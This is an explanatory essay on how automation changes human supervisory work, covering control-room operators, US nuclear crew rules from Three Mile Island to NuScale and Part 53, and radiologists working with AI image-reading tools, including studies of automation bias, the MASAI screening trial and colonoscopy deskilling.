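Operators used to walk among the equipment, reading gauges and turning valves by hand. From the 1930s manufacturers sold controllers, driven by compressed air, that made these adjustments automatically. Engineers then learned to send readings through tubes as air pressure, so a company could put the instruments for a whole plant in one room, where operators watched walls of dials and pen recorders. In 1975 Honeywell and Yokogawa introduced distributed control systems, in which small computers around the plant run the control loops and send their readings to screens.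 One person at a console can now supervise hundreds of loops, while outside operators take samples, look for leaks and work the valves that have no motor.

Screens also made alarms easier to add. On an old panel each alarm needed its own lamp and wiring, but on a computer an engineer can add one in minutes. In July 1994 a lightning storm upset several units at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and about five hours later part of the plant exploded. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The control system also showed a valve as open when it was shut. Alarms had taken over much of the monitoring, but there were so many that they made it harder for the operators to intervene.

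### What happened to operators' skill

James Bright of Harvard Business School studied 13 of the most automated US plants of the 1950s and published the results in *Automation and Management* (1958). He ranked machinery on 17 levels, from the bare hand to a machine that anticipates what is needed and adjusts itself. He argued that mechanization at the lower levels raises the skill a job requires, because the worker controls a faster and more powerful tool, but that the requirement levels off and then falls once the machine begins to control itself. On the most automatic lines, the operator might only need to watch for a warning light and call someone. Managers at the time commonly assumed that automation would require a more skilled workforce.

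Bright's curve of this rise and fall summarized his judgement of many jobs, not measurements. It showed what a job requires while the machine works and left out the times when operators have to take over, which worried Bainbridge. The curve is therefore better evidence of what employers would look for when hiring than of what a plant needs from its operators over twenty years.

Shoshana Zuboff, also at Harvard Business School, reached a less gloomy conclusion thirty years later. *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) draws partly on her visits to pulp and paper mills that were moving operators from the mill floor to computer screens. The older operators had judged the process by the sound of a boiler or the feel of the pulp, which Zuboff called action-centred skill. In the control room they had only numbers, which many did not believe at first, and they wanted to go out and look. To do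 the new job well, they had to picture the process from the data and reason about causes, which she called intellective skill.

Zuboff thought managers could use computers simply to replace human effort, or could also give operators the information the computers produced, such as the running cost of each grade of paper, and let them use it to improve the process. She found that managers often hesitated to do the latter, because operators who understood the data were taking over part of the managers' job.

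The two accounts can be reconciled. Bright was right that the old skill would lose its value, and Zuboff found a new one that his scale did not include. Whether the new skill develops depends on what the employer lets operators do between alarms. Many of Zuboff's operators had also worked on the floor first and could connect a number on the screen with a pipe they had stood beside, so her study could not show how well people would learn from the screen alone.

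### Jobs, pay and output

The effects of automation on these occupations are hard to infer from US job counts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has published the counts on a broadly consistent basis only since 1999, when it adopted a new classification of occupations. Its count of chemical plant and system operators has fallen since the mid-2000s. But it counts people who run a whole process separately from people who tend a particular piece of chemical equipment, so an employer who divides the work between those jobs differently can move workers from one count to the other without dismissing anyone.

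A second difficulty is that refinery closures can remove operators' jobs even when controls don't improve. The Energy Information Administration counted 301 operable refineries in the United States at the start of 1982 and 132 at the start of 2024. Capacity was about 18 million barrels a day on both dates, so the average refinery more than doubled in size. Each control room needs people around the clock whatever the refinery's size, so concentrating the same capacity in fewer refineries reduces the number of operators. Better controls probably helped companies run larger units with the same crew, but many small refineries closed in the 1980s because the federal oil rules that had favoured them ended in 1981.

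US power stations generated about 4 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2005 and slightly more in 2023, but coal's share fell from about half to about a sixth. Gas-fired stations need fewer people than coal-fired ones for the same output, and solar and wind farms seldom have their own control rooms. A fall in the number of power plant operators may therefore mostly reflect the switch from coal to cheap gas.

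The Bureau forecast that the number of nuclear operators would fall by about a third between 2020 and 2030, one of the steepest declines it expected in any occupation. Since the law fixed the size of a reactor's crew, a loss on that scale could come only from closing reactors. Owners have since begun reopening closed reactors, starting with Palisades in Michigan, which weakens the forecast, again for reasons unrelated to automation.

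Pay has stayed high. As a group, power plant operators and the dispatchers who direct electricity around the grid had median earnings of about $100,000 in 2023, roughly twice the median for all US workers. This may reflect the skill the job still requires, but it could also compensate workers for night shifts, long training and responsibility for very expensive equipment.

### A distillation column run by a learned controller

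Even highly automated plants have valves that operators still set by hand because ordinary control loops handle them badly. One example was a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant then owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. The column ran partly on waste heat, and both the heat supply and the weather varied, so operators had to keep adjusting the valves from experience to maintain the liquid level and product quality.

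In early 2022 Yokogawa, which makes control systems, used a controller based on reinforcement learning to operate those valves. The controller had learned by trial and error, on a simulator of the plant, which actions lead to good results. It ran the column for 35 days without a break. The owner adopted it permanently in 2023, after about a year of use. The companies reported that it used 40 percent less steam than manual control had and reduced the operators' workload.

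The operators kept the rest of their job, including running the other units and responding to faults. But they no longer controlled the part of the column that had still been manual, so they lost daily practice in the hardest control task on the unit. Regular periods of manual control would preserve the skill but would use more steam.

### The crew US law required after Three Mile Island

Chemical companies can usually decide how many operators they need, but owners of US nuclear power stations cannot, largely because of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators believed the valve had closed and the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted.

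Until then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US reactors, had required very few people. One operator had to be at the controls while the reactor ran, and a licensed senior operator had to be on site or on call, according to the NRC's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2024). In July 1983 the agency set minimum numbers for every shift. A station with one running reactor needs two senior operators, who are licensed to direct others, and two operators. Under NRC guidance, a station should also have enough licensed people for five rotating shifts, which means at least 20 people to fill those four positions.

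The agency added another job more quickly. By January 1, 1980, every station had to have a shift technical advisor on duty. The advisor needed a degree in science or engineering, or equivalent training, and had to be able to work out what was happening in an accident and advise the shift supervisor. The advisor was not to touch the controls or give orders, and had only to check the people who monitored the plant.

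The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) meant the shift technical advisor's job to be temporary. It said the need might end once stations had better-qualified supervisors and better control rooms, but according to the NRC's *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (2021), it never specified how much better they had to be. In 1985 it allowed a senior operator with the right education to fill the role as well, and in 1989 it reaffirmed that the role was worthwhile. More than forty years after the Three Mile Island accident, every operating US reactor still had an advisor on shift, either a separate person or a senior operator who also filled the role, even though operators by then had better training, realistic simulators and redesigned displays. This case suggests that a temporary supervisory job can last for decades if nobody defines the condition for ending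 it.

### Keeping a licence active

Nuclear regulators also require licensed operators to keep practising. Gan and Gan report that an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each calendar quarter to keep a licence active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. The quarterly minimum is therefore 56 to 60 hours, compared with three takeoffs and landings every 90 days for an airline pilot. A full-time operator reaches it within about two weeks, so the rule mainly affects managers and instructors who hold licences but rarely work shifts.

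Hours on shift keep an operator familiar with the plant and its current condition, but they do little for the skills needed in an accident, because nothing goes wrong on most shifts. To maintain those skills, the NRC requires operators to take an operating test every year and, as part of their continuing training, to practice specified abnormal events annually, on a simulator where necessary. This is close to the remedy Bainbridge recommended, and it is expensive. A reactor that earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year can cover the cost of training its crew more easily than a small one can.

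### Three operators for twelve reactors

NuScale Power designed a station of up to 12 small reactors, each of which would produce 50 megawatts, about a twentieth of the output of a typical large reactor. The NRC's 1983 staffing table did not cover more than two reactors run from one control room, and a separate clause required a licensed operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor, which could have meant 12 people. NuScale proposed a crew of six in 2015. After testing that crew, it proposed a crew of three, with two senior operators, one operator and no shift technical advisor. The NRC accepted the plan in May 2021.

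| Crew on each shift | Reactors | Output | Output per licensed operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, the 1983 minimum for one large reactor | 1 | about 1,000 MW | about 250 MW |
| 12, one at the controls of each NuScale reactor | 12 | 600 MW | 50 MW |
| 6, NuScale's 2015 proposal | 12 | 600 MW | 100 MW |
| 3, the plan approved in 2021 | 12 | 600 MW | 200 MW |

The number of reactors per operator rises sixteenfold, from a quarter to four, but each NuScale operator would oversee slightly less electricity output than an operator at a large reactor does. The smaller crew brings the labour cost of small reactors roughly into line with that of large ones, and the design would have been very hard to sell without it.

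NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021), which includes the NRC's evaluation, describes how the company tested the three-person crew. Two crews worked through three scenarios in a simulator of the 12-reactor control room. In one scenario, a reactor core was damaged. Another combined a serious event at one reactor with further problems at a second. In the third, a single event affected all the reactors, and the crew had to shut down the affected ones by hand. NuScale added automation failures, and observers recorded whether and how quickly the crews completed each task, how heavy the operators found the workload, and how well they understood the state of the plant.

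The crews completed every task except an administrative one with no deadline, which they put aside to deal with a fault. Workload rose at times but stayed within what the NRC considered acceptable. The participants had taken part in earlier tests and received another 30 hours of simulator training, but only three of the 20 events in the scenarios had come up in that training.

Two crews and three scenarios made six runs, and even if the runs were independent, six successes out of six are statistically compatible with a crew that fails in more than a third of such events. The scenarios also tested overload, whereas the usual difficulty in a very reliable plant is that nothing happens for months. All three operators were in the control room from the start of each run, although the plan allows one to be elsewhere on the site. The NRC judged that this difference did not matter because two people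 could manage the few actions the plant might need.

That judgement depended more on the reactor's design than on the test. NuScale's safety analysis did not rely on human action in any accident the plant is designed to withstand. Automatic systems would put each reactor into a safe state and keep it there for at least 72 hours without anyone intervening. For rarer accidents, in which several safety systems fail together, the analysis identified two important human actions, both simple enough for one operator to perform from the control room. NuScale argued that because operators had so little to do, adding more of them would not improve the chances of success. The approval applies only while the design keeps these features, so a more powerful version that needed further human actions would require a new evaluation.

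In NuScale's design, software takes over part of the shift technical advisor's work and colleagues take over the rest. At existing reactors, the advisor compares readings from around the control room to judge whether the plant's critical safety functions, such as cooling the core, are still working. NuScale's displays monitor these functions continuously and direct operators to the relevant procedure. The second senior operator can give a second opinion, and the crew would have time to telephone an engineer.

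The NRC's independent advisers supported the plan with some reservations. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NuScale Topical Report* (2021) calls it a major departure from decades of practice and a possible precedent. The committee recommended adding an independent engineer to the crew during the first station's startup and early operation. It also warned that operators might become overconfident in the computer displays, and wanted training to include confusing partial failures as well as complete ones. This is sound advice, because operators would notice a blank screen more easily than one that is wrong about one reactor in twelve. No NuScale station is operating yet, so nobody knows how the crew would perform after several uneventful years.

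### Which reactors can do without human action

NuScale's plan was an exception for one design. In 2026 the NRC turned the reasoning behind it into a general rule, Part 53, which took effect on April 29. The law firm Perkins Coie notes in *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* that the rule is optional. Existing reactors keep their fixed crews. Under Part 53, an applicant proposes its own staffing plan rather than taking the number of operators from a table. It must support the plan with analysis and tests, and follow it once the NRC approves it.

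Part 53 also creates a class of plant in which operators have no credited role in safety, called a self-reliant-mitigation facility. eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026), from the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists five things the design must demonstrate:

- The plant meets its safety limits without relying on anyone to act during an accident.
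- The risk assessment reaches the same result for the whole range of events it analyses.
- An analysis of who or what performs each function assigns no safety function to a credited human action.
- No credible human mistake can disable the safety features, and no credible equipment failure leaves them needing manual operation.
- The plant needs no important human action to have adequate layers of backup protection.

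The fourth requirement treats the operator as a possible cause of accidents as well as a protection against them. A plant that could stay safe without intervention only if operators took no wrong action would not meet this requirement.

In its response to public comments on the rule, NRC (2026) says the key question is whether safe operation relies on the operator, so a plant's level of automation is not decisive. One commenter wanted digital software and controls named as an accepted way to meet the fourth requirement. The agency refused, saying that this would not meet the requirement's intent, which is highly robust protection such as inherent physical features or engineered barriers against human error. It says elsewhere in the document that applicants may use automation to meet the criteria, so software is not excluded, but a developer who relies on it will probably have more to prove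 than one whose reactor cools itself by natural circulation.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked that a plant qualify if it needed no human action for a set period, such as 72 hours. The NRC refused this too. It requires the plant to reach a defined safe end state with no credited human action, however long that takes. The new class is meant for designs that go further than NuScale's, whose 72 hours would not be enough on their own and whose two important human actions might also be an obstacle.

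### What a general licence allows

Self-reliant plants still have operators, but their licences are less demanding. An ordinary reactor operator must apply to the NRC individually, meet medical standards and renew the licence. An operator at a self-reliant plant gets a general licence automatically on taking a job at the controls, after passing the company's training and examination. The NRC approves the training and examination programme but not each exam, sets no medical standard, and receives a list of names once a year. It can still suspend a person's licence for misconduct. Unlike individually licensed operators, generally licensed operators may keep up their proficiency on a simulator.

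The NRC estimated that a plant using general licences would save about two million dollars. Removing a position would save far more over time. Filling one position around the clock takes five and a half people. If each is paid $100,000 a year, removing the position would save $550,000 a year in pay, or two million dollars in less than four years.

Part 53 makes such reductions possible partly by tying operators less closely to a single site. One licence can now cover several reactors at different sites, provided the reactors are comparable and the same company employs the operator. The rule also does not specify where operators must work. A company running ten small reactors in remote towns would need about 55 people to staff one operator position at each, but only five or six if the NRC accepted a plan with a single position for all ten. The rule does not guarantee approval, and the company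 would have to show that one person could cope if several reactors had trouble at once.

The NRC still requires licensed operators who work remotely to be able to shut a reactor down immediately from wherever they are. The proposed rule stated this only for self-reliant plants, but the agency extended it to all plants after a commenter pointed out the gap. It relaxed other kinds of supervision. eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* (2026) allows an automatic system, instead of an operator, to refuse changes that could be unsafe when a plant automatically adjusts its output to follow electricity demand.

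The shift technical advisor has no direct successor, but every plant must have engineering expertise available to its operators. The engineer can be off site and need only answer a call within a time the NRC accepts. The industry wanted to drop the requirement for a four-year degree, but the NRC kept it on the grounds that situations may arise that neither training nor written procedures cover.

That reason is also the best argument against relying so heavily on credited actions. Safety analysts can credit or rule out only what they have thought of. The operating theatre staff that Hollnagel and Dekker describe did essential work that no designer had listed, and a reactor crew may do the same. The NRC answers that the physical design has to keep the public safe even if the crew contributes nothing, and that operators remain free to help. This is persuasive for a reactor that cools itself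 whatever happens, but less so for one whose safety depends on many components working as the analysts assumed.

One commenter on the general licence wanted these operators to meet medical standards like those for other reactor operators. Another, the reactor developer Hybrid Power Technologies, thought the rule focused too much on operators and wanted companies to certify their own. The NRC replied that it could not allow this because the Atomic Energy Act requires the agency itself to set uniform conditions for licensing operators. There is no longer an engineering case for a credited human role at a self-reliant plant, but the Act still requires anyone who works the controls to have a licence. The NRC can make that licence easier to get and can approve smaller crews, but only Congress can abolish the licence requirement.

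## Radiologists and AI that reads medical images

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, the United States is short of radiologists. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an economist's estimate that the number of practicing radiologists grew by about 10 percent over the decade. The US population grew by about 6 percent over the same period.

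Hospitals also kept training radiologists. US residency programmes, in which new doctors learn a specialty, offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, 4 percent more than in 2024, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been listed for more than 60 days. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiologists' employment to grow by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations, according to *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a CNN story republished by GRASP Lab.

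Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier. A slightly older figure from Works in Progress, $520,000, was 48 percent above the 2015 average, or roughly a tenth higher after inflation. Restricted supply partly explains this. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, pays for much of the country's medical training and has largely capped the number of posts it funds since 1997. Radiologists also spend five or six years in residency, so hospitals cannot fill a shortage quickly.

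Caseloads in radiology also rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. If that figure is a national total and the number of radiologists grew steadily, the average radiologist was reading about 17 percent more scans by the end of the period. AI probably wasn't the main reason, because only around 30 percent of US radiologists used it routinely in 2025, according to an article from CUNY's journalism school.

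Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis. That narrower prediction has held up better. In 2017 the model CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and companies now sell models that beat radiologists on benchmark tests for many other diseases.

### Why better image reading has not cut jobs

Demand for scans has grown for reasons that have little to do with AI. Older people have at least twice as much imaging as everyone else, and the US population is ageing. Emergency doctors order scans to save time and to protect themselves from lawsuits. Faster service also creates demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, Vancouver General's radiologists became 27 percent more productive on plain X-rays and 98 percent more productive on CT scans within a year. Yet hospitals laid off no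 radiologists, according to Works in Progress, and imaging per insured American rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

Better AI would probably strengthen this effect by making scans even cheaper and faster. But growing demand protects radiologists' jobs only while a person has to read each extra scan. In the early 2000s, digital images made radiologists faster, but they still read the scans themselves, so that period is an imperfect guide to what happens when software does the reading.

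Another explanation is that radiologists do much more than read images. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that reading took up only 36 percent of their time. They also supervised examinations, discussed results with other doctors, taught, and decided how patients should be scanned. If AI took over all the reading and the other work per scan stayed the same, each radiologist could handle about 56 percent more scans (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56). Demand would have to rise by the same amount to keep everyone employed, as it roughly did between 2000 and 2008.

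The 36 percent figure may understate how exposed many radiologists are. A reader of the Works in Progress article objected that the study counted meals and personal time, as well as teaching and hands-on procedures that many radiologists don't do. By the same calculation, a radiologist who spends two thirds of the day on images could handle three times as much work if AI took over that part. The protection that radiologists get from their other tasks would also weaken if AI learned to do more of them, such as choosing scan settings and writing to the referring doctor.

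AI models that read medical images often do worse in hospitals than in tests. Their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from an unfamiliar hospital, where the equipment and record-keeping may differ. Of the models whose developers reported the number of test sites in 2024, 38 percent were tested on data from a single hospital. One radiologist described a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding because they left bright streaks on the image. Most models also detect only one finding in one type of scan, so a hospital would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work.

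These weaknesses are the most likely to shrink as AI improves. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a commercial mammography model that scores each examination from 1 to 10 for breast cancer risk. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45 percent of the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings.

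Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Like the staffing table for nuclear control rooms, this payment rule can remain in force after its technical justification has gone, until somebody rewrites it.

Medicare has misjudged this kind of technology before. Starting in 2001, it paid radiologists about $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with computer-aided detection, early software that marked suspicious areas. By 2010, radiologists were using it on about 74 percent of US mammograms. But researchers who studied 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics with the software did 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

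Liability is another reason physicians stay involved. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of US malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one faulty program could harm many patients before anyone noticed. Many policies now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. A long record of safe use could persuade insurers to relax this requirement, since it would give them the data to price the risk.

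The law may eventually push doctors towards AI. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, that a doctor who rejects a correct AI recommendation might be liable for ignoring available information. The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have contributed to the harm.

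A much more accurate model would therefore leave radiologists relying mainly on payment rules, liability and the work they do away from the images.

### Supervisors of AI, or doctors who use it

Most radiologists still read scans themselves rather than supervising AI the way a control room operator supervises a plant. Much of their software gives them no diagnosis to check. Some programs, for example, sharpen images or move urgent cases up the queue. In a trial at four stroke centres, software that spotted a blocked artery and alerted the treatment team reduced the time to the start of clot removal by about 11 minutes. When such a program sends no alert, the radiologist still has to read the scan.

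Detection software brings the job closer to supervision. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that the software can slow radiologists down because they have to decide which of its findings are real. Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan, told CUNY that AI had given him more decisions to make every day. Software that drafts reports may save time instead. Radiologists who use Rad AI's program for writing the conclusions of reports mostly check what it writes, and the company says the program saves them close to an hour per shift.

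The growth in radiology jobs is therefore weak evidence that supervisory jobs last, because hardly anyone yet has a full-time job checking the work of an AI radiologist. Radiology jobs grew while software helped with part of the work and rules kept a doctor responsible for all of it.

Such a job might be worth having even if the AI were the better reader. In Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*, Langlotz gives the example of software that finds 95 percent of lung nodules when radiologists find 90 percent. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss only 0.5 percent. In practice, people and software often miss the same faint nodules. The gain also depends on radiologists knowing when to overrule the software, and they will sometimes be wrong.

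Nina Kottler, a radiologist and AI executive, suggests tracking how often each radiologist accepts the AI's results. If a tool is right 95 times out of 100, a radiologist who accepts 99 of those results must have accepted at least four of its five mistakes. But a radiologist who accepts exactly 95 could still have accepted all five mistakes and rejected five correct results. A practice would need cases with known answers to check which results were rejected correctly.

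### What radiologists do with the AI's answer

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) ran the most informative experiment on this question in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 180 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients, varying whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI had only the X-rays but, on its own, was more accurate than almost two thirds of the radiologists.

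Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the patient's history did. The predictions improved accuracy when they were confident and reduced it when they were uncertain. Radiologists also took longer when they saw the predictions.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as more independent than they were. Suppose a radiologist's reading of an X-ray raises the odds of disease fourfold, and so does the AI's. Together they should raise the odds sixteenfold if they rely on independent evidence, but only about fourfold if both are based on the same shadow, because the AI's agreement then adds almost nothing.

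The researchers then worked out the best way to divide the cases, given how radiologists behaved. Most should go to either a radiologist or the AI working alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. This counts against supervision becoming the radiologist's main job, because radiologists would handle the cases they read better than the AI, and nobody would check the rest. But the participants were new to the tool, and training or a better display might change how they used it.

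Other experiments found the opposite mistake, automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with category suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. Sánchez notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of software in clinical use, so the experiment shows that experts can be misled but not how often this happens in a hospital.

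Software can also mislead radiologists by failing to flag a cancer. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. Skitka's students made similar errors when their computer aid failed to announce an event, but these readers were professionals looking at material they knew well.

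Radiologists can underweight AI in some conditions and trust it too much in others. Those in Agarwal's study saw probabilities and had no particular reason to trust them, while those in Dratsch's study saw a definite category from a system that had just been right ten times in a row. A hospital's software will also be right most of the time, so over-reliance seems the greater danger after long use.

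### The Swedish trial that replaced a second reader

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested using an AI score to determine whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. In Sweden, as in many European countries, two radiologists normally read every screening examination. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

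Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They mainly tested whether AI-supported screening led to more interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The first row of the table comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

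| MASAI trial | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to count the new method as no worse if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 percent higher. The estimated rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the method narrowly passed. The 29 percent rise in cancers found at screening was a clearer result.

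Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or it may mean treating some women for cancers that would never have harmed them. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, and it tested one AI system in one country.

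Reading workload fell by 44.2 percent, and the triage rule accounts for nearly all of the drop. Reading an examination once instead of twice halves its workload, so a reduction of this size implies that about 88 percent of examinations had a single reader.

A hypothetical programme that screens a million women a year, with two readings per woman and 50 readings an hour, would need 40,000 hours of work, or 25 full-time radiologists at 1,600 hours a year. MASAI's method would reduce that to 14. Some of the lost work could return through wider screening. Guidelines now recommend screening younger and older women as well, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Adding ages 45–49 and 70–74 to a programme for women aged 50–69 would increase the number of women screened by roughly half and the number of radiologists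 from 14 to about 21, still fewer than the original 25.

Few radiologists are likely to lose their jobs because of this in the near future. Screening programmes are short of radiologists, who also examine women with suspicious results and carry out biopsies. In a news release quoted by AJMC (2026), Gommers said the saved time could let radiologists do other clinical work and might shorten waiting times. The saving would also be smaller in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each screening mammogram, so there is no second reader to replace.

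But a single reader who sees a low score may look less carefully, and a colleague no longer examines the same images independently. MASAI's results suggest that the benefits outweighed any such effect during the trial. However, the trial's radiologists had learned to read mammograms without this software, just as Bainbridge's first generation of plant operators had learned to run plants by hand, so later radiologists may do worse.

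### Images that no person reads

The next step would be to remove the remaining reader from low-risk examinations. If two radiologists read only the examinations with a score of 10 and AI handled the rest alone, the imaginary programme would need about three readers instead of 14. But in the comparison of the two software versions, even the newer one gave a score of 10 to examinations containing only 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, so radiologists would not have seen the rest. A programme might accept that loss if the AI found enough cancers that people miss, but MASAI did not test this arrangement, because a radiologist read every examination.

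The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already allows AI to work alone in another field. It has cleared IDx-DR to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina and can cause blindness. In a trial with 900 people who had diabetes, the system detected 87.2 percent of cases and gave a correct negative result for 90.7 percent of those without the disease. Clinics may use it only for adults with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. They must supply two photographs, and the software has to reject poor images and refer the patient to a specialist. Its maker compensates clinics for mistakes if they have followed these instructions.

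Since 2021, US clinics have also had a billing code for autonomous retinopathy screening, so payment rules can accommodate software that works alone. Uptake was slow at first. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a large insurance database and found only about 15,000 claims for this service up to mid-2023, although more than 30 million people in the US have diabetes. The screening replaces little of radiologists' work, since eye specialists normally read retinal photographs.

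In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays by itself when it is highly confident that they are normal and sends the rest to a radiologist. This is close to the division of labour that Agarwal and colleagues favour. Because it removes the easiest readings, radiologists see a higher proportion of sick patients and take longer on the average image, so headcount falls by a smaller percentage than the number of images they read.

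AI tools that report images without a physician remained marginal to radiology in the United States in 2026, though figures on how many images they reported are scarce. The FDA sets much stricter requirements for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor, and a hospital still could not bill Medicare for a radiology study without a physician's final reading. According to GRASP Lab, the FDA had authorised 1,041 AI devices for radiology as of early 2026, nearly all of them to assist physicians.

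### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence on how AI affects doctors' unaided performance comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often endoscopists at four Polish centres found at least one adenoma in colonoscopies done without AI, before and after the centres introduced the software.

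The centres began using the software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists did both sets. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

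The endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients when they used AI, compared with 22.4 percent without it in the same months and 28.4 percent before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the software's benefits, if doctors in the unaided group had become less watchful through using it on other patients. The low rate with AI also supports a less worrying explanation, that patients in the later months had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered both rates.

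The mix of patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI. Patients in the later unaided group were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust properly for the reason for each examination, because it was unknown in more than a third of cases, and they had no record of how long the endoscopists spent looking.

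The detection rate also fell unevenly, from 37.5 to 22.4 percent for the five women endoscopists and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent for the fourteen men. The five women therefore accounted for about two thirds of the drop in detections, and their earlier results may have been unusually good by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas detected, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, instead describe the result as skill reallocation, meaning that doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and pay more attention to other parts of the examination. They sensibly recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. However, the study did not measure whether the other parts of the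 examination improved, so it cannot confirm reallocation. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to establish whether the effect was real. Gan and Gan caution that the study cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the patients.

Later research has found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. None of the differences was statistically significant.

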